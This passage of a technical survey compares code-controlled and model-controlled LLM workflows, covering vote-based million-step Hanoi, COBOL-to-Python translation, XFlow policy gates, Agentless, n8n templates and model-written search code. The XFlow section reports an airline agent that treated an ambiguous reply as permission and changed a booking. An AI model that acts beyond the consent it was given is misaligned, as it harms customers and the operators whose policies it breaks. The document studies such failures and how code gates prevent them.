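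Meyerson and colleagues estimated from a sample of steps that a lead of three votes would give at least a 95% chance of success. By the formula, this requires an error rate below about 1 in 274. Their model's error rate was on the order of 1 in 1,000 for replies of normal length. At that rate, a step takes three votes on average, so the whole puzzle takes about 3.15 million calls, not counting discarded replies. The researchers say that choosing gpt-4.1-mini over the other commercial models saved thousands of dollars. They used the puzzle to test long sequences of model calls, and they acknowledge that ordinary code can solve it.

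Voting on longer stretches would cost much more, because two long answers rarely agree on every move. The researchers' cost formula includes a factor of 1 / p^(m−1) for m moves per call. With p = 99% and 1,000 moves per call, the whole puzzle would cost about 23,000 times as much as with one move per call. Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting on the results of many-step turns brought only marginal gains.

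The program completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. Nearly all the calls went into the first three votes on each step, but step 10,241 took 18 votes. In some replies at that step, the model read a peg's list of disks from the wrong end and mistook the bottom disk for the top one. These replies had the same illegal move but recorded the resulting position in two different ways, so the program split the wrong votes between two candidates.

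| Question | One long answer | The million-step program |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the next step? | The model | The model, by applying a given rule; code counts the votes |
| Where is the state kept? | In the context window | In the program, as the winning reply described it |
| Who judges progress? | The model | Agreement between replies, after a check of their form |
| What does a backtrack restore? | Whatever the model writes out again | Nothing, because the program never reopens a step |
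| Who decides to stop? | The model, or the limit on tokens | Code, after a fixed number of steps |

### When every sample makes the same mistake

The voting formula assumes that errors are independent. In a test on 10,000 steps, two runs never made an error on the same step, which supports the assumption. But in the full run, the first two replies were both wrong on more steps than the one or two expected by chance. Discarding long and badly formed replies removed some of these shared errors. Among replies of more than about 700 tokens, roughly one in ten was wrong. In one of them, the model wrongly decided that three moves were legal, kept going back over the same reasoning ("Wait, maybe the stacks are not as we think") and ran out of tokens.

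Voting can do harm if one step is much harder than the rest. *Toward Reliable Design of LLM-Enabled Agentic Workflows* (Yang and Zhu, 2026) calculates the reliability of a sequence as the product of the reliabilities of its steps. If a model is 99.99% accurate on 999 steps and 20% accurate on one, its average accuracy is 99.91%. With that accuracy on every step, it would have a 41% chance of completing all 1,000, but the product of the actual accuracies is only 18%. If the wrong replies on the hard step are all the same, voting until one answer leads by three makes the other steps almost perfect but cuts the hard step's accuracy to 1 / (1 + 4³) ≈ 1.5%, so the overall chance also falls to about 1.5%.

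Pushkin and Abbé found such hard steps in Checkers Jumping, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves with n pieces of each colour. o4-mini and GPT-5.2 got some steps wrong more than half the time. They usually chose the right move but then miscopied the board. On their hardest steps, o4-mini tended to drop a red piece from a long row of identical letters, while GPT-5.2 tended to add a blue one. Different models mostly had trouble with different steps, so a vote among several models might help.

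LEAD, the proposed method, first samples several independent predictions of the next step and accepts the answer if they all agree. If they disagree, it generates sequences of eight moves, some starting from the current position and some from the one before. It keeps only the sequences that match the moves already made and chooses the current step by a vote among them. Starting earlier can greatly improve accuracy. On its hardest step with 15 pieces of each colour, GPT-5.2 was right 50% of the time when it started at that step, 74% when it started one move earlier and 100% when it started two moves earlier.

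| Pieces of each colour | Moves | o4-mini, voting | o4-mini, LEAD | GPT-5.2, voting | GPT-5.2, LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 76% | 100% | – | – |
| 12 | 168 | 16% | 56% | – | – |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 76% | 20% | 100% |
| 14 | 224 | – | – | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 255 | – | – | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 288 | – | – | 96% | 100% |
| 17 | 323 | – | – | 0% | 80% |

With voting alone, GPT-5.2 almost always solved the puzzles with 14 and 16 pieces but failed on the one with 15. A constant error rate can't produce this pattern, but a few hard steps that occur only at certain sizes can. With o4-mini, LEAD used four to five times as many tokens as voting alone, and with GPT-5.2 on the largest puzzle it used about 21 times as many. LEAD was not always better, since with Qwen3 and 14 pieces it solved 84% of the puzzles and voting alone solved all of them.

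### A method supplied in advance

Every prompt in the million-step program contained the rule for choosing the next move, so the program did not search for anything. Its result therefore shows that a model can carry out a known procedure reliably, but provides little evidence about problems where nobody knows the procedure. The method also requires dividing the work into steps that a model usually gets right, and recognising when two answers are the same, which is harder for free text than for moves.

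Meyerson and colleagues tried, on a small scale, to remove the first restriction. In a multiplication test, gpt-4.1-mini proposed ways to split each problem into two simpler ones, and other calls voted on the proposals and the results. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with two six-digit numbers.

### How recovery changes the picture

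The formula p^s assumes that a single mistake ruins the task. Suppose instead that the system repairs a share r of its mistakes before they do lasting harm. The chance of finishing s steps without an unrepaired mistake is then (1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))^s. For p = 99% and 1,000 steps, repair makes an enormous difference:

| Mistakes repaired | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| None | 0.004% |
| 90% | 37% |
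| 99% | 90% |

A coding agent can have a time horizon of many hours without being nearly perfect at each step, partly because a failing test gives it a chance to correct a mistake.

A system can recover from a mistake only if it can detect the mistake and the task still allows a solution. In Hanoi, every legal move is reversible, so a wrong one adds moves but never makes the puzzle unsolvable. In Checkers Jumping, pieces can't move backwards, so a wrong move can make the puzzle unsolvable. Neither the million-step program nor LEAD ever goes back to a step it has accepted. LEAD's longer sequences only make a wrong choice less likely.

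Both programs also let the model write the new position, which made errors harder to recover from. If the winning reply drops a piece from the board, the program has no correct board to compare it with. Ordinary code could have calculated each new position from the chosen move and rejected illegal moves. This would have prevented the copying errors in Checkers Jumping and ruled out both wrong candidates at step 10,241.

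## The same work under program control and under model control

The million-step Hanoi program succeeded where long single answers had failed, but it also used a different model, split the task into individual moves and chose each move by vote. Its success therefore doesn't show how much it helps to let code set the order of the steps. To measure that, researchers have to keep the model, prompts and tools the same and vary only whether code or the model controls the run.

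### Translating COBOL programs into Python

In *Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization*, Lwin and Kumar (2026) compare program control with model control in a system that translates COBOL into Python. COBOL is an old programming language that few programmers know well, but many financial and government systems still depend on it. Both versions of the system used the same three models and the same six tools, which could read, write and list files, fetch web pages, run commands and operate the version-control program git.

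Under program control, the model wrote the Python, and the program applied it to the files, validated it and tested it in a fixed order. If there were several ways to apply an edit, the program tried them in the same order every time until one worked. Under model control, the model chose which tools to use, how to respond to failures and when to stop.

| Question | Program control | Model control |
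|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the next step? | Code, in a fixed order | The model |
| Where is the state kept? | In the files and the program | In the files and the context window |
| Who judges progress? | Validation and tests at fixed points | The model, using the results of the tools it runs |
| What does a backtrack restore? | Nothing; code only retries, within limits | Earlier files, if the model uses git to restore them |
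| Who decides to stop? | Code | The model |

The programs came from the NIST COBOL85 suite, a standard set for checking conformance to the 1985 version of the language. It has 382 programs, of which 367 ran in this experiment, and they average about 1,200 lines. Each comes with tests whose correct results are known. The researchers translated each program several times and reported four measures:

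- *Accuracy* is the share of test inputs for which the translation gives the same output as the original.
- *Full success* is the share of runs whose translation runs without errors and passes every test.
- The *5th percentile* is the accuracy near the bottom of the repeated runs of a program.
- The *worst tenth* is the average accuracy of the worst 10% of those runs.

| Model | Control | Accuracy | Full success | 5th percentile | Worst tenth |
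|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Program | 0.966 | 0.902 | 0.959 | 0.953 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Model | 0.964 | 0.918 | 0.956 | 0.949 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Program | 0.969 | 0.910 | 0.962 | 0.956 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Model | 0.964 | 0.937 | 0.958 | 0.951 |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | Program | 0.961 | 0.872 | 0.951 | 0.943 |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | Model | 0.958 | 0.906 | 0.941 | 0.934 |

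With all three models, program control was slightly more accurate, but model control produced more fully correct translations. Both can be true because model control failed less often but did worse when it failed. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, 9.8% of runs under program control fell short of full success. If the successful runs were perfectly accurate, these runs account for the whole 3.4% of missing accuracy, so they got about 65% of outputs right. Under model control, 8.2% of runs fell short, and by the same calculation they got about 56% right. The gap is larger with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at about 66% under program control and 43% under model control.

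Someone who discards every translation that fails a test should therefore prefer model control, if cost doesn't matter. If a programmer is going to finish the faulty translations by hand, program control may leave less to fix.

The difference in cost was much larger. A successful translation in the arithmetic and sequential-file test groups often took 1.75 to 2.25 million tokens under model control and roughly 400,000 to 700,000 under program control. Lwin and Kumar put the saving at up to 3.5 times. They also estimate that a successful translation in the sequential-file group cost over $140 under model control and about $40 under program control. These amounts look too high for the token counts. At 2.25 million tokens, $140 works out to about $62 per million, which is more than GPT-4 cost in 2023 even for output tokens.

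Spending the savings on rerunning the cheaper version whenever a test fails would help less than it seems, because the same programs probably failed almost every time. The 5th percentile is very close to the average, whereas if failures were spread randomly across programs, a program's worst runs would be far below its average.

### Are the differences reliable?

Lwin and Kumar emphasise in their abstract that program control improves the worst runs and reduces variation, but omit the success rates, which favour model control. They report both sets of findings in the results section. Lwin is also affiliated with Astrio, whose public code repository hosts the system.

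Program control's advantage in the worst runs comes mostly from its higher average. With GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the 5th percentile is 0.7 points below the average under program control and 0.6 points below it under model control, so model control was slightly steadier. Only Grok Code Fast 1 was clearly steadier under program control, with a gap of 1.0 points compared with 1.7 under model control.

The paper doesn't report the number of repeats, confidence intervals or significance tests. If each of the 367 programs had run once under each kind of control, the standard error of the difference in success rates would be about two percentage points, and the observed differences of 1.6, 2.7 and 3.4 points would all be within two standard errors. With ten independent runs per program, all three would exceed two standard errors, but repeated runs aren't independent if the same programs keep failing.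 The accuracy differences of 0.2 to 0.5 points are equivalent to at most two of the 367 programs going from completely wrong to completely right.

Each difference has the same direction in all three models, which is some evidence that the differences are real. But if each direction were decided by a coin toss, the three results on any one measure would still match a quarter of the time.

The test counts also contain errors. The passed tests for the program-controlled translations add up to 9,084, but the printed total is 9,006. For model control, they add up to 9,029, not the printed 8,986. Problems like these are too small to explain the saving in tokens, so that saving is the experiment's most reliable result.

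### Should a model ever run a loop?

Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-Code*, argue that it is a category error to let a model control loops, branches and the order of steps. Their example is a task to summarise eight web pages and write a report. Ordinary code can do it like this:

```
E1  summaries = []
E2  for address in addresses:        # eight web pages
E3      summaries.append(model("Summarise this page", fetch(address)))
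E4  return model("Write a report", summaries)
```

A model that controls the loop might fetch the first page twice, skip the fifth or stop early. Each of its decisions is sampled, so small chances of error compound over a long task. A better model makes these errors less often, but only code guarantees that line E3 runs eight times.

The guarantee holds but covers only part of the task. If each summary has a 99% chance of being accurate, the chance that all eight are is 0.99⁸ ≈ 92%, whether code or a model runs the loop. The code also does exactly what its author wrote, even when that no longer makes sense. If the fifth address leads to a login form, line E3 will still request a summary of it. A model running the loop might look for another copy of the page.

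Qi and colleagues give the model more control than their argument suggests. Their programs can prompt the model for the next stage and branch on its answer. For an open-ended task, such as exploring code for security problems, the program caps the number of steps and checks whether to stop, while the model chooses what to do at each step. The model's output affects the path, but only within options and limits that the code sets.

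Qi and colleagues also accept that exploratory tasks with no known structure may benefit from model control, and they limit their claim to workflows whose structure is known in advance. Translating COBOL is such a workflow, so Lwin and Kumar's experiment tests the claim. Model control used far more tokens, as Qi and colleagues would expect, but it also had the higher rate of full success, whereas they would expect it to be less reliable.

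### Context that grows with steps or with depth

An agent loop uses more tokens partly because every call reads the whole history again. Suppose each of the eight pages has 5,000 tokens and each summary has 200. Under model control, the model receives a page, summarises it and requests the next one. By the eighth page, its input contains all eight pages and seven summaries. Under program control, each summary requires only one page, and the report requires only the summaries. Ignoring the instructions, the totals are as follows:

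| | Model control | Program control |
|---|---|---|
| Longest input, 8 pages | 41,600 tokens | 5,000 tokens |
| Total read, 8 pages | 227,200 tokens | 41,600 tokens |
| Total read, 80 pages | about 17 million tokens | 416,000 tokens |

With ten times as many pages, the model reads about 76 times as much under model control but only ten times as much under program control. The price difference is smaller if the server reuses earlier computation, as it does for Codex.

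Qi and colleagues apply the same principle to programs in which one function calls another. During a call, the model reads the context of that call and of the calls above it. When the call finishes, only a short summary remains. For example, a program that reviews changes to a code repository can start a separate call for each changed file. Each call reads its file and returns a summary to the parent call. Qi and colleagues therefore say that the input grows with the depth of the calls, O(depth), instead of the number of steps, O(steps).

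This isn't strictly true, because the parent still collects a summary from every call. With 1,000 files and 200 tokens per summary, it would read 200,000 tokens. The program can reduce that by summarising groups of summaries, but this adds a level of depth, and each round of summarising may lose a detail that turns out to matter. Qi and colleagues make the same objection to agent loops that shorten their history. Their system keeps the full record for debugging, but no model call reads all of it.

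### 86.8% on OSWorld

To show that the design works, Qi and colleagues built an agent that operates a computer through its screen and tested it on OSWorld, a set of tasks on a real desktop. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agent completed 86.8% of the tasks with a limit of 15 steps. The strongest earlier system in their comparison, Holo3, completed 80.4% with a limit of 100 steps.

The overall scores don't appear to cover the same tasks. Qi and colleagues designed the agent for three kinds of task and list results only for those. In the leaderboard figures they copied, Sonnet 4.6 beats another model, Kimi K2.6, on all three but has a lower overall score, 72.1% against 73.1%. The leaderboard's overall score must therefore include other kinds of task. It is fairer to compare the three separately:

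| Kind of task | Sonnet 4.6 on the leaderboard | Sonnet 4.6 with LLM-as-Code |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome browser | 78.5% | 93.5% |
| Several applications | 60.2% | 80.0% |
| Operating system | 91.7% | 100.0% |

The improvement is still large, but it can't all be credited to program control. The new agent was built for these kinds of tasks and probably differs from the leaderboard entry in its prompts and how it reads the screen. A step may also mean something different in the two systems, since code can call the model several times within one step. Qi and colleagues didn't test a version in which the model ran the loop with the same prompts and tools.

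### Enforcing a few rules around a loop

A developer can also leave the loop to the model and have code enforce only the rules that matter most. *XFlow* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on simulated customer service for a shop, an airline and a telecom company. An agent could complete a customer's request and still break company policy. In one case, an airline passenger wanted to correct the name on a booking. The agent asked whether the date of birth was still right, took the answer as permission and changed the booking. With XFlow, the code blocked the change until the passenger had explicitly agreed.

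Across two models and three companies, these gates raised the share of runs that followed policy by 3.5 to 36.3 percentage points, while task success changed by between −2.3 and +4.1 points. The largest gain was in telecom with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The plain agent completed 99.1% of those tasks but followed policy in only 63.7% of runs, and with the gates both figures were 100%. An agent can therefore have a high success rate and still violate policy often. Some of the gain is to be expected, because Li and colleagues measured compliance using rules taken from the same policies that the gates are meant to enforce.

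They also added a gate to mini-SWE-agent, a simple agent loop for repairing software, so that it couldn't submit a repair until a local test had passed. Its score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, rose from 77.4% to 79.8%. It solved 12 more problems, a gain that could be due to chance.

### Agentless and SWE-agent in 2024

In 2024, program control had the advantage in software repair. Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, asked whether the job needed an agent at all. Their program repaired a reported bug in three phases:

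1. *Localisation*: the model picked suspicious files from a list of the repository's contents, and a similarity search added others. The model then narrowed these down to classes and functions, and finally to places to edit. The program drew four sets of places.
2. *Repair*: the model wrote ten candidate repairs for each set, 40 in all.
3. *Validation*: the model wrote tests that tried to reproduce the bug. The program ran these and the project's existing tests on the candidates, then chose a repair by majority vote among those that did best.

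SWE-agent used an agent loop instead. Xia and colleagues compared published results on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 problems:

| System | Control | Model | Problems solved | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless | Program | GPT-4o | 32.0% | $0.70 |
| AutoCodeRover-v2 | Model | GPT-4o | 30.7% | – |
| Moatless | Model | GPT-4o | 24.7% | $0.14 |
| SWE-agent | Model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.0% | $1.62 |
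| SWE-agent | Model | GPT-4o | 18.3% | $2.53 |

With GPT-4o, SWE-agent used more than six times as many tokens as Agentless and solved far fewer problems. But another agent, AutoCodeRover-v2, solved nearly as many problems as Agentless, and Moatless cost a fifth as much as Agentless. Part of Agentless's lead over SWE-agent also came from its 40 candidates and its tests. Agentless solved 27.0% without the new tests and 25.7% when it chose among candidates by vote alone, which was still more than SWE-agent solved with either model.

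The new tests helped even though many were faulty. Of the 213 that reproduced a bug, only 94 passed with the developers' own repair applied. For 42% of the problems, a correct repair was among the 40 candidates, so choosing better could have solved up to 30 more problems.

OpenAI adopted Agentless to demonstrate the programming ability of GPT-4o and o1. Xia and colleagues said that agents misused their tools, got confused over 30 or 40 turns and let one wrong step affect everything that followed. They attributed these problems partly to the limited abilities of the models at the time.

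### What a fixed pipeline can't foresee

*PatchPilot* (2025) describes a weakness of Agentless's fixed pipeline, which can't go back and reconsider the cause of a bug if every repair fails validation. In about 82% of cases, the first phase of Agentless included the file that the developers had changed. In most of the others, the later phases had little chance of fixing the bug because they never looked at that file. An agent that sees a test fail can open another file. A pipeline's designer can add a step that returns to localisation, but has to foresee the need for it and for every other kind of recovery.

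Training inside agent loops has also strengthened the case for them since 2024, because it gives models practice in the decisions that Xia and colleagues criticised. But models can also be trained to work under program control. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes models trained by reinforcement learning to write repairs within a simplified version of Agentless, where the model doesn't plan actions or operate tools.

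A developer can also use program control for one part of a job and model control for another. Borman, Wandabwa and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Generalist LLMs*, did this at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. Their system follows fixed steps to turn a diagram of a business process into an agent that can carry it out. They compared it on ten processes with Roo and Cline, two general coding agents that used the same model. Its agents used tools correctly more often, by about 9 to 20 percentage points, and took over 95% fewer tokens to build. However, the researchers wrote the ten processes themselves, and each had a single correct path for any given input.

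The finished agents ran a ReAct-type loop, although the processes could have run as fixed graphs. Borman and colleagues give two main reasons. The first is that customers may correct something they said earlier, so the agent has to be able to change its plan. The second is that staff who don't program can adjust an agent by editing its written instructions.

*Progressive Crystallization* (2026) proposes gradually moving work from model control to program control. An agent handles a new kind of problem first, and once its approach has proved effective, the system converts the record of its actions into a fixed workflow. The agent stage uses 10,000 to 50,000 tokens per run. A mixed version, which calls the model only to interpret or classify, uses 1,000 to 5,000, and a fully fixed version doesn't use a model. The savings depend on the same kind of problem recurring.

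### Why SWE-bench Verified no longer settles the question

Scores on coding benchmarks are much higher now than when Agentless was published. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports that the top score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 97.0% by September 2026. The models have also become much better, so the increase doesn't show that loops work better than pipelines. With scores this close to the maximum, there is also little room for one design to score much higher than another.

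Some of the score also reflects faulty tests and memorization. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model often failed. At least 82 of them (59.4%) had serious flaws, such as tests that required a function name the problem never mentioned. A model that solved every other problem in the benchmark but none of these 82 would score 83.6%. To reach 97%, it would have to pass at least 67 of the 82.

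That is easier for a model that remembers the original repair. All the leading models OpenAI tested could reproduce the repair or exact details of the problem description for some tasks. When *BenchChecker* (2026) excluded problems that models had probably seen in training, the leading scores on SWE-bench Verified fell by up to 11.8%. On problems that would take a person one to four hours, those scores fell by more than 20%.

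OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but it reports that leading models' scores on the benchmark's 731 public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a revised version, had to repair or remove 66% of the problems.

Comparing two designs that use the same model avoids some of these difficulties, because the model has memorized the same answers in both cases. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* includes such a test, in which changing the program around an open-weight model affected cost more than accuracy. The COBOL experiment had a similar result.

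### What people build

Most people who automate work with a language model use it for tasks other than repairing software. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) analysed 6,003 public templates for n8n, a platform on which users connect apps and services by drawing a diagram. A typical template sorts incoming email, has a model write replies and saves them as drafts. The most common uses of the model were writing text (31%), extracting information (18%) and planning or acting as an agent (17%).

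Most templates combine the model with ordinary code. Only 23% are a simple chain of steps, while many others have branches or loops. The most common arrangement puts a step of ordinary logic both before and after the model. Many templates also contain agents that can call tools, so the program often controls the overall workflow while the model controls a smaller part within it.

Tang and colleagues traced what could happen to the model's output:

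| Path from the model's output | Share of templates |
|---|---|
| Through code to an outside action, such as sending a message | 41.8% |
| Directly to an outside action | 26.5% |
| To no outside action that they could find | 22.7% |
| Through a person's approval to an outside action | 2.8% |
| Unclear | 6.2% |

The real share with a direct path may be higher than 26.5%, because if any of a template's paths went through code or a person, the researchers classified the whole template by that path. The code may also do little checking, since it can be a step that only converts the output to another format.

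Few templates prepare for mistakes by the model. About 30% have some form of error handling, but the researchers could connect it to the model's output in only 11%. Even then, the template usually retries or continues, which doesn't help if the output is wrong but has the right format.

One template for processing invoices includes more checks. The model extracts the amounts from an invoice, and code then repairs the format, looks for duplicates and compares the result with existing records. The workflow sends ambiguous cases to a person to decide. But none of these checks compares the extracted amounts with the original invoice, so a plausible wrong amount could still get through.

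The diagrams show that a fixed workflow can send a wrong message, just as an agent can, unless its author has added a check or an approval step. They don't show how often anything goes wrong. Public templates are also often examples or tutorials, and companies may add safeguards before using them.

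## Search programs that the model itself writes

Most of the systems described so far call a model again for every new task, and often for every step. A model can instead write code that does the work. In Thought of Search, the model writes two parts of a search program once, and ordinary code does the rest. AlphaEvolve has a model rewrite a program thousands of times to raise the program's score, and a Recursive Language Model writes new code while working on a task.

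### Thought of Search

Every search needs a successor function and a goal test. Tree of Thoughts calls a model to generate successors at every step. In *Thought of Search* (Katz, Kokel and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 writes the successor function and goal test in Python, and a standard breadth-first or depth-first search then runs without calling the model again.

Katz and colleagues wanted to recover two properties of classical search. An algorithm is *sound* if every solution it returns is valid, and *complete* if it always finds a solution when one exists. Tree of Thoughts, RAP and LATS are neither, because the model can propose an illegal step or omit a step that the search needs. A developer could add code that rejects illegal steps, but they point out that code able to recognise legal steps may also be able to generate them, which would make the calls to the model unnecessary.

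For the Game of 24, one version of GPT-4's code comes down to this:

```
K1  successors(state):
K2      for each pair of numbers a, b in state:
K3          rest = the other numbers
K4          for r in a + b, a × b, |a − b|, a / b, b / a:
K5              add rest + [r] to the list
K6  is_goal(state): state has one number, and it equals 24
```

Getting both functions right took 2.2 calls on average, including corrections that a person requested after reading the code. A breadth-first search then went through all 1,362 games in two to seven seconds, about as long as a single call to GPT-4 took at the time. Katz and colleagues estimated how many calls other designs would need for the same games:

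| Design | Calls for 1,362 games |
|---|---|
| One answer per game | 1,362 |
| ReAct | 4,086 |
| Tree of Thoughts | 102,000 |
| RAP | 245,000 |
| LATS | 286,000 |
| Thought of Search | 2.2 |

The estimate for Tree of Thoughts assumes that the program keeps 5 states, generates 5 candidates from each and runs for 3 steps, which takes 75 calls per game. This estimate is low because the program also rates each candidate several times. At the 246 calls per game estimated earlier for one set of settings, the total would be about 335,000 calls. The figure for Thought of Search stays at 2.2 calls however many games there are, but it leaves out the time a person spends checking the code.

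The method also solved all 502 of RAP's Blocksworld puzzles after an average of 3.8 calls. On 4,000 logic questions, it got every answer and every proof right, whereas RAP got 94.2% of the answers and 78.8% of the proofs right. The search also filled in all 20 crossword boards, but this result is less impressive because the researchers had given it ten possible answers for each clue, including the correct one, while Tree of Thoughts had to generate its own.

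### When the written function is wrong

The search is sound and complete only if the two functions are correct. In Blocksworld, GPT-4 sometimes wrote code that copied only the outer layer of a nested list, so changing the new state also changed the old one.

*Automating Thought of Search* (Cao, Katz and colleagues) gives examples from the Game of 24. One successor function turned 1, 1, 4 and 6 into 6 and 5. It added 1 and 4 but lost the other 1, probably because it removed every 1. A search using this function can reach 24 without using all four numbers, so it is unsound. A goal test that accepts 24 with a leftover 1 has the same effect. Omitting successors can make the search incomplete, which is harder to notice because the program just reports that no solution exists.

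The goal test at K6 seems to contain a mistake of this second kind. The only way to make 24 from 3, 3, 8 and 8 is 8 / (3 − 8/3). Python rounds 8/3 and gets 23.99999999999999 instead of 24, so the code would find no solution. Katz and colleagues report that one of the 1,362 games has no solution and that all five versions of the code gave this result. But exactly 1,362 of the 1,820 possible games with numbers from 1 to 13 can be solved, so the collection probably contains only solvable games. The one reported as unsolvable may well be 3, 3, 8 and 8. Calculating with exact fractions would fix the error.

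An omission can be harmless. Line K4 never produces a negative number, although 4 − 6 = −2 is a legal step. This makes no game unsolvable, because any solution that uses negative numbers can be rewritten without them.

Cao and colleagues used unit tests, instead of a person, to check the code. People still write the tests, which check, for example, that 24 alone is a goal, that 24 and 1 together are not, and that each step leaves one fewer number. When a test fails, the program sends the model the failing example and asks for a new version of the code. With five different models, this took between 2 and 10 calls per problem on average and gave nearly 100% accuracy. However, the goal test at K6 would pass both of these unit tests for goals and still fail on 3, 3, 8 and 8.

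Such functions are harder to get right for more complicated problems. Tuisov, Vernik and Shleyfman (2025), in *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics*, worked on problems with unlimited numeric quantities, such as trading goods between markets. They used the model only to write heuristics, and wrote the successor functions and goal tests by hand because they considered current models too unreliable to write them.

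### Heuristics written by a model

Breadth-first search was enough for the Blocksworld puzzles above, which had four or five blocks and at most 866 states. With hundreds of blocks, a search needs a heuristic. A mistake in a heuristic is less serious than one in a successor function, because it usually slows the search but doesn't make the solution invalid.

In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) had a language model write Python heuristics for problems from the 2023 International Planning Competition. Each *domain*, such as Blocksworld, has a formal description of the possible actions, when each is allowed and what it changes. For each domain, the researchers sent the model the same request 25 times and got 25 heuristics. They tried each one in a best-first search on 99 training tasks, kept the one that solved the most, and used it on 90 much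 larger test tasks. In Blocksworld, the largest task had 29 blocks in training and 488 in testing.

The heuristic selected for Blocksworld is a simple one written by DeepSeek-R1. For every block in the wrong place, it adds 1, plus 2 for each block on top of it. It can overestimate the number of moves needed, which is acceptable when any valid plan will do.

| Heuristic, all in the same Python planner | Test tasks solved (of 720) |
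|---|---|
| None | 120 |
| FF, a standard general-purpose heuristic | 243 |
| Written by a small model trained on R1's output | 214 |
| Written by Gemini 2.0 Flash | 296 |
| Written by DeepSeek-R1 | 373 |

The best of six general-purpose heuristics, run in a much faster planner written in C++, solved 324 tasks. R1's heuristics cost about 77 cents per domain. Of R1's 200 candidates, 8.5% crashed on every training task, compared with 64.5% of the small model's. These crashes matter little as long as some of the other candidates are good, because the method keeps only one in 25.

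R1's heuristics did not perform best in every domain. In Floortile, where robots paint a floor without trapping themselves, R1's heuristics solved 4 tasks and FF solved 10. In Rovers, the R1 heuristic guided the search less well than FF but solved more tasks, because the planner could calculate it faster.

Tuisov and colleagues show that the method also works on problems that standard planning languages can't easily express, such as a version of Pac-Man with predictable ghosts. Their best set of heuristics, written by GPT-4.1, solved 16 of 20 Pac-Man tasks, while a hand-written heuristic solved 14 and breadth-first search solved 1. On 360 numeric competition tasks, the GPT-4.1 set solved 247, and the best single planner they tested solved 217. A combination of six existing heuristics solved 295, but the researchers had chosen those six using results on the same tasks. Heuristics from the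 reasoning models GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved fewer of the numeric tasks than GPT-4.1's, at 220 and 225.

### Does a planner have to be complete?

A model can also write a *policy*, a function that picks the next action without any search. *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (Chen, Zenn and colleagues, 2025) compared policies with heuristics on all ten competition domains. A few lines of code around each policy kept it sound by replacing any illegal action with a random legal one and returning a plan only after reaching the goal. The policy was still incomplete, since it could keep choosing actions forever without reaching the goal.

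| Program | Complete | Tasks solved (of 900) |
|---|---|---|
| Search with a model-written heuristic | Yes | 397 |
| The same search, also trying the policy's choices | Yes | 424 |
| LAMA, a leading conventional planner | Yes | 557 |
| Policy alone | No | 563 |
| Policy or combined search, whichever did better on small tasks in that domain | No | 630 |

The policies solved every task in six domains but none in Floortile or in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. The researchers conclude that soundness is important but completeness is not always necessary. A complete search is certain to find a solution only if it has unlimited time and memory, and each program here had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes. Within those limits, a fast incomplete program may solve more tasks than a slow complete one.

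The experiment supports the conclusion about completeness better than the one about soundness. All the programs were sound, so Chen and colleagues had to rely on earlier studies, in which models that wrote out whole plans failed at easy problems. Some of the policies' plans were also very long. In Transport, a delivery domain, some were up to 100 times longer than LAMA's, partly because the policy made random moves and then reversed them.

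Many of these domains are decades old, so a model may have seen solutions to them in training. To test this, Chen and colleagues replaced every name with a meaningless symbol, so that "at dog kitchen" became "p2 o1 o3". The policies still solved every task in three domains, but they did much worse in Blocksworld and Satellite. Remembering a familiar domain may therefore explain some of the results, but it can't explain all of them.

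### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

The 25 heuristics in the experiment by Corrêa and colleagues were independent, and the model never saw how any of them had performed. FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Nature* in December 2023, gives its best programs back to the model to improve. In outline, it works like this:

```
F1  store = [(starting program, its score)]
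F2  repeat until the budget runs out:
F3      parents = a few programs from the store, mostly high-scoring ones
F4      child = model("Write a better version", parents)
F5      run child and calculate its score
F6      if it ran correctly: add (child, score) to the store
```

FunSearch is an evolutionary algorithm in which the model makes the mutations. Ordinary code chooses the parents at F3 and calculates the score at F5, so the model never scores its own programs. If the code always picked the highest-scoring program, the store would soon fill with variants of it. FunSearch therefore divides the store into separate groups. It periodically empties the worse half of the groups and restarts each with a good program from a surviving group.

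One of FunSearch's problems was to find the largest possible *cap set*, a set of points in a grid with three positions in each dimension, no three of them on a line. In eight dimensions, the largest previously known set had 496 points. FunSearch found a program that builds one with 512. A computer can check the set very quickly, but FunSearch generated on the order of a million programs to find it.

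AlphaEvolve, which Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025, can change programs with hundreds of lines, whereas FunSearch changes a single short function. The user marks the parts that may change and supplies the scoring code. The model receives earlier programs with their scores and replies with edits, each of which gives a piece of code to find and its replacement. A fast model proposes most of the edits and a stronger one proposes the rest. The scoring code can start with quick tests, so that bad programs are rejected before the longer tests. With better models and larger edits than FunSearch, AlphaEvolve often needs only thousands of samples.

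### How AlphaEvolve saved one multiplication

Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices by the usual method takes 4³ = 64 multiplications of numbers. In 1969, Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. A 4 × 4 matrix is a 2 × 2 arrangement of 2 × 2 blocks, so applying his method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a 48-multiplication method for matrices of complex numbers.

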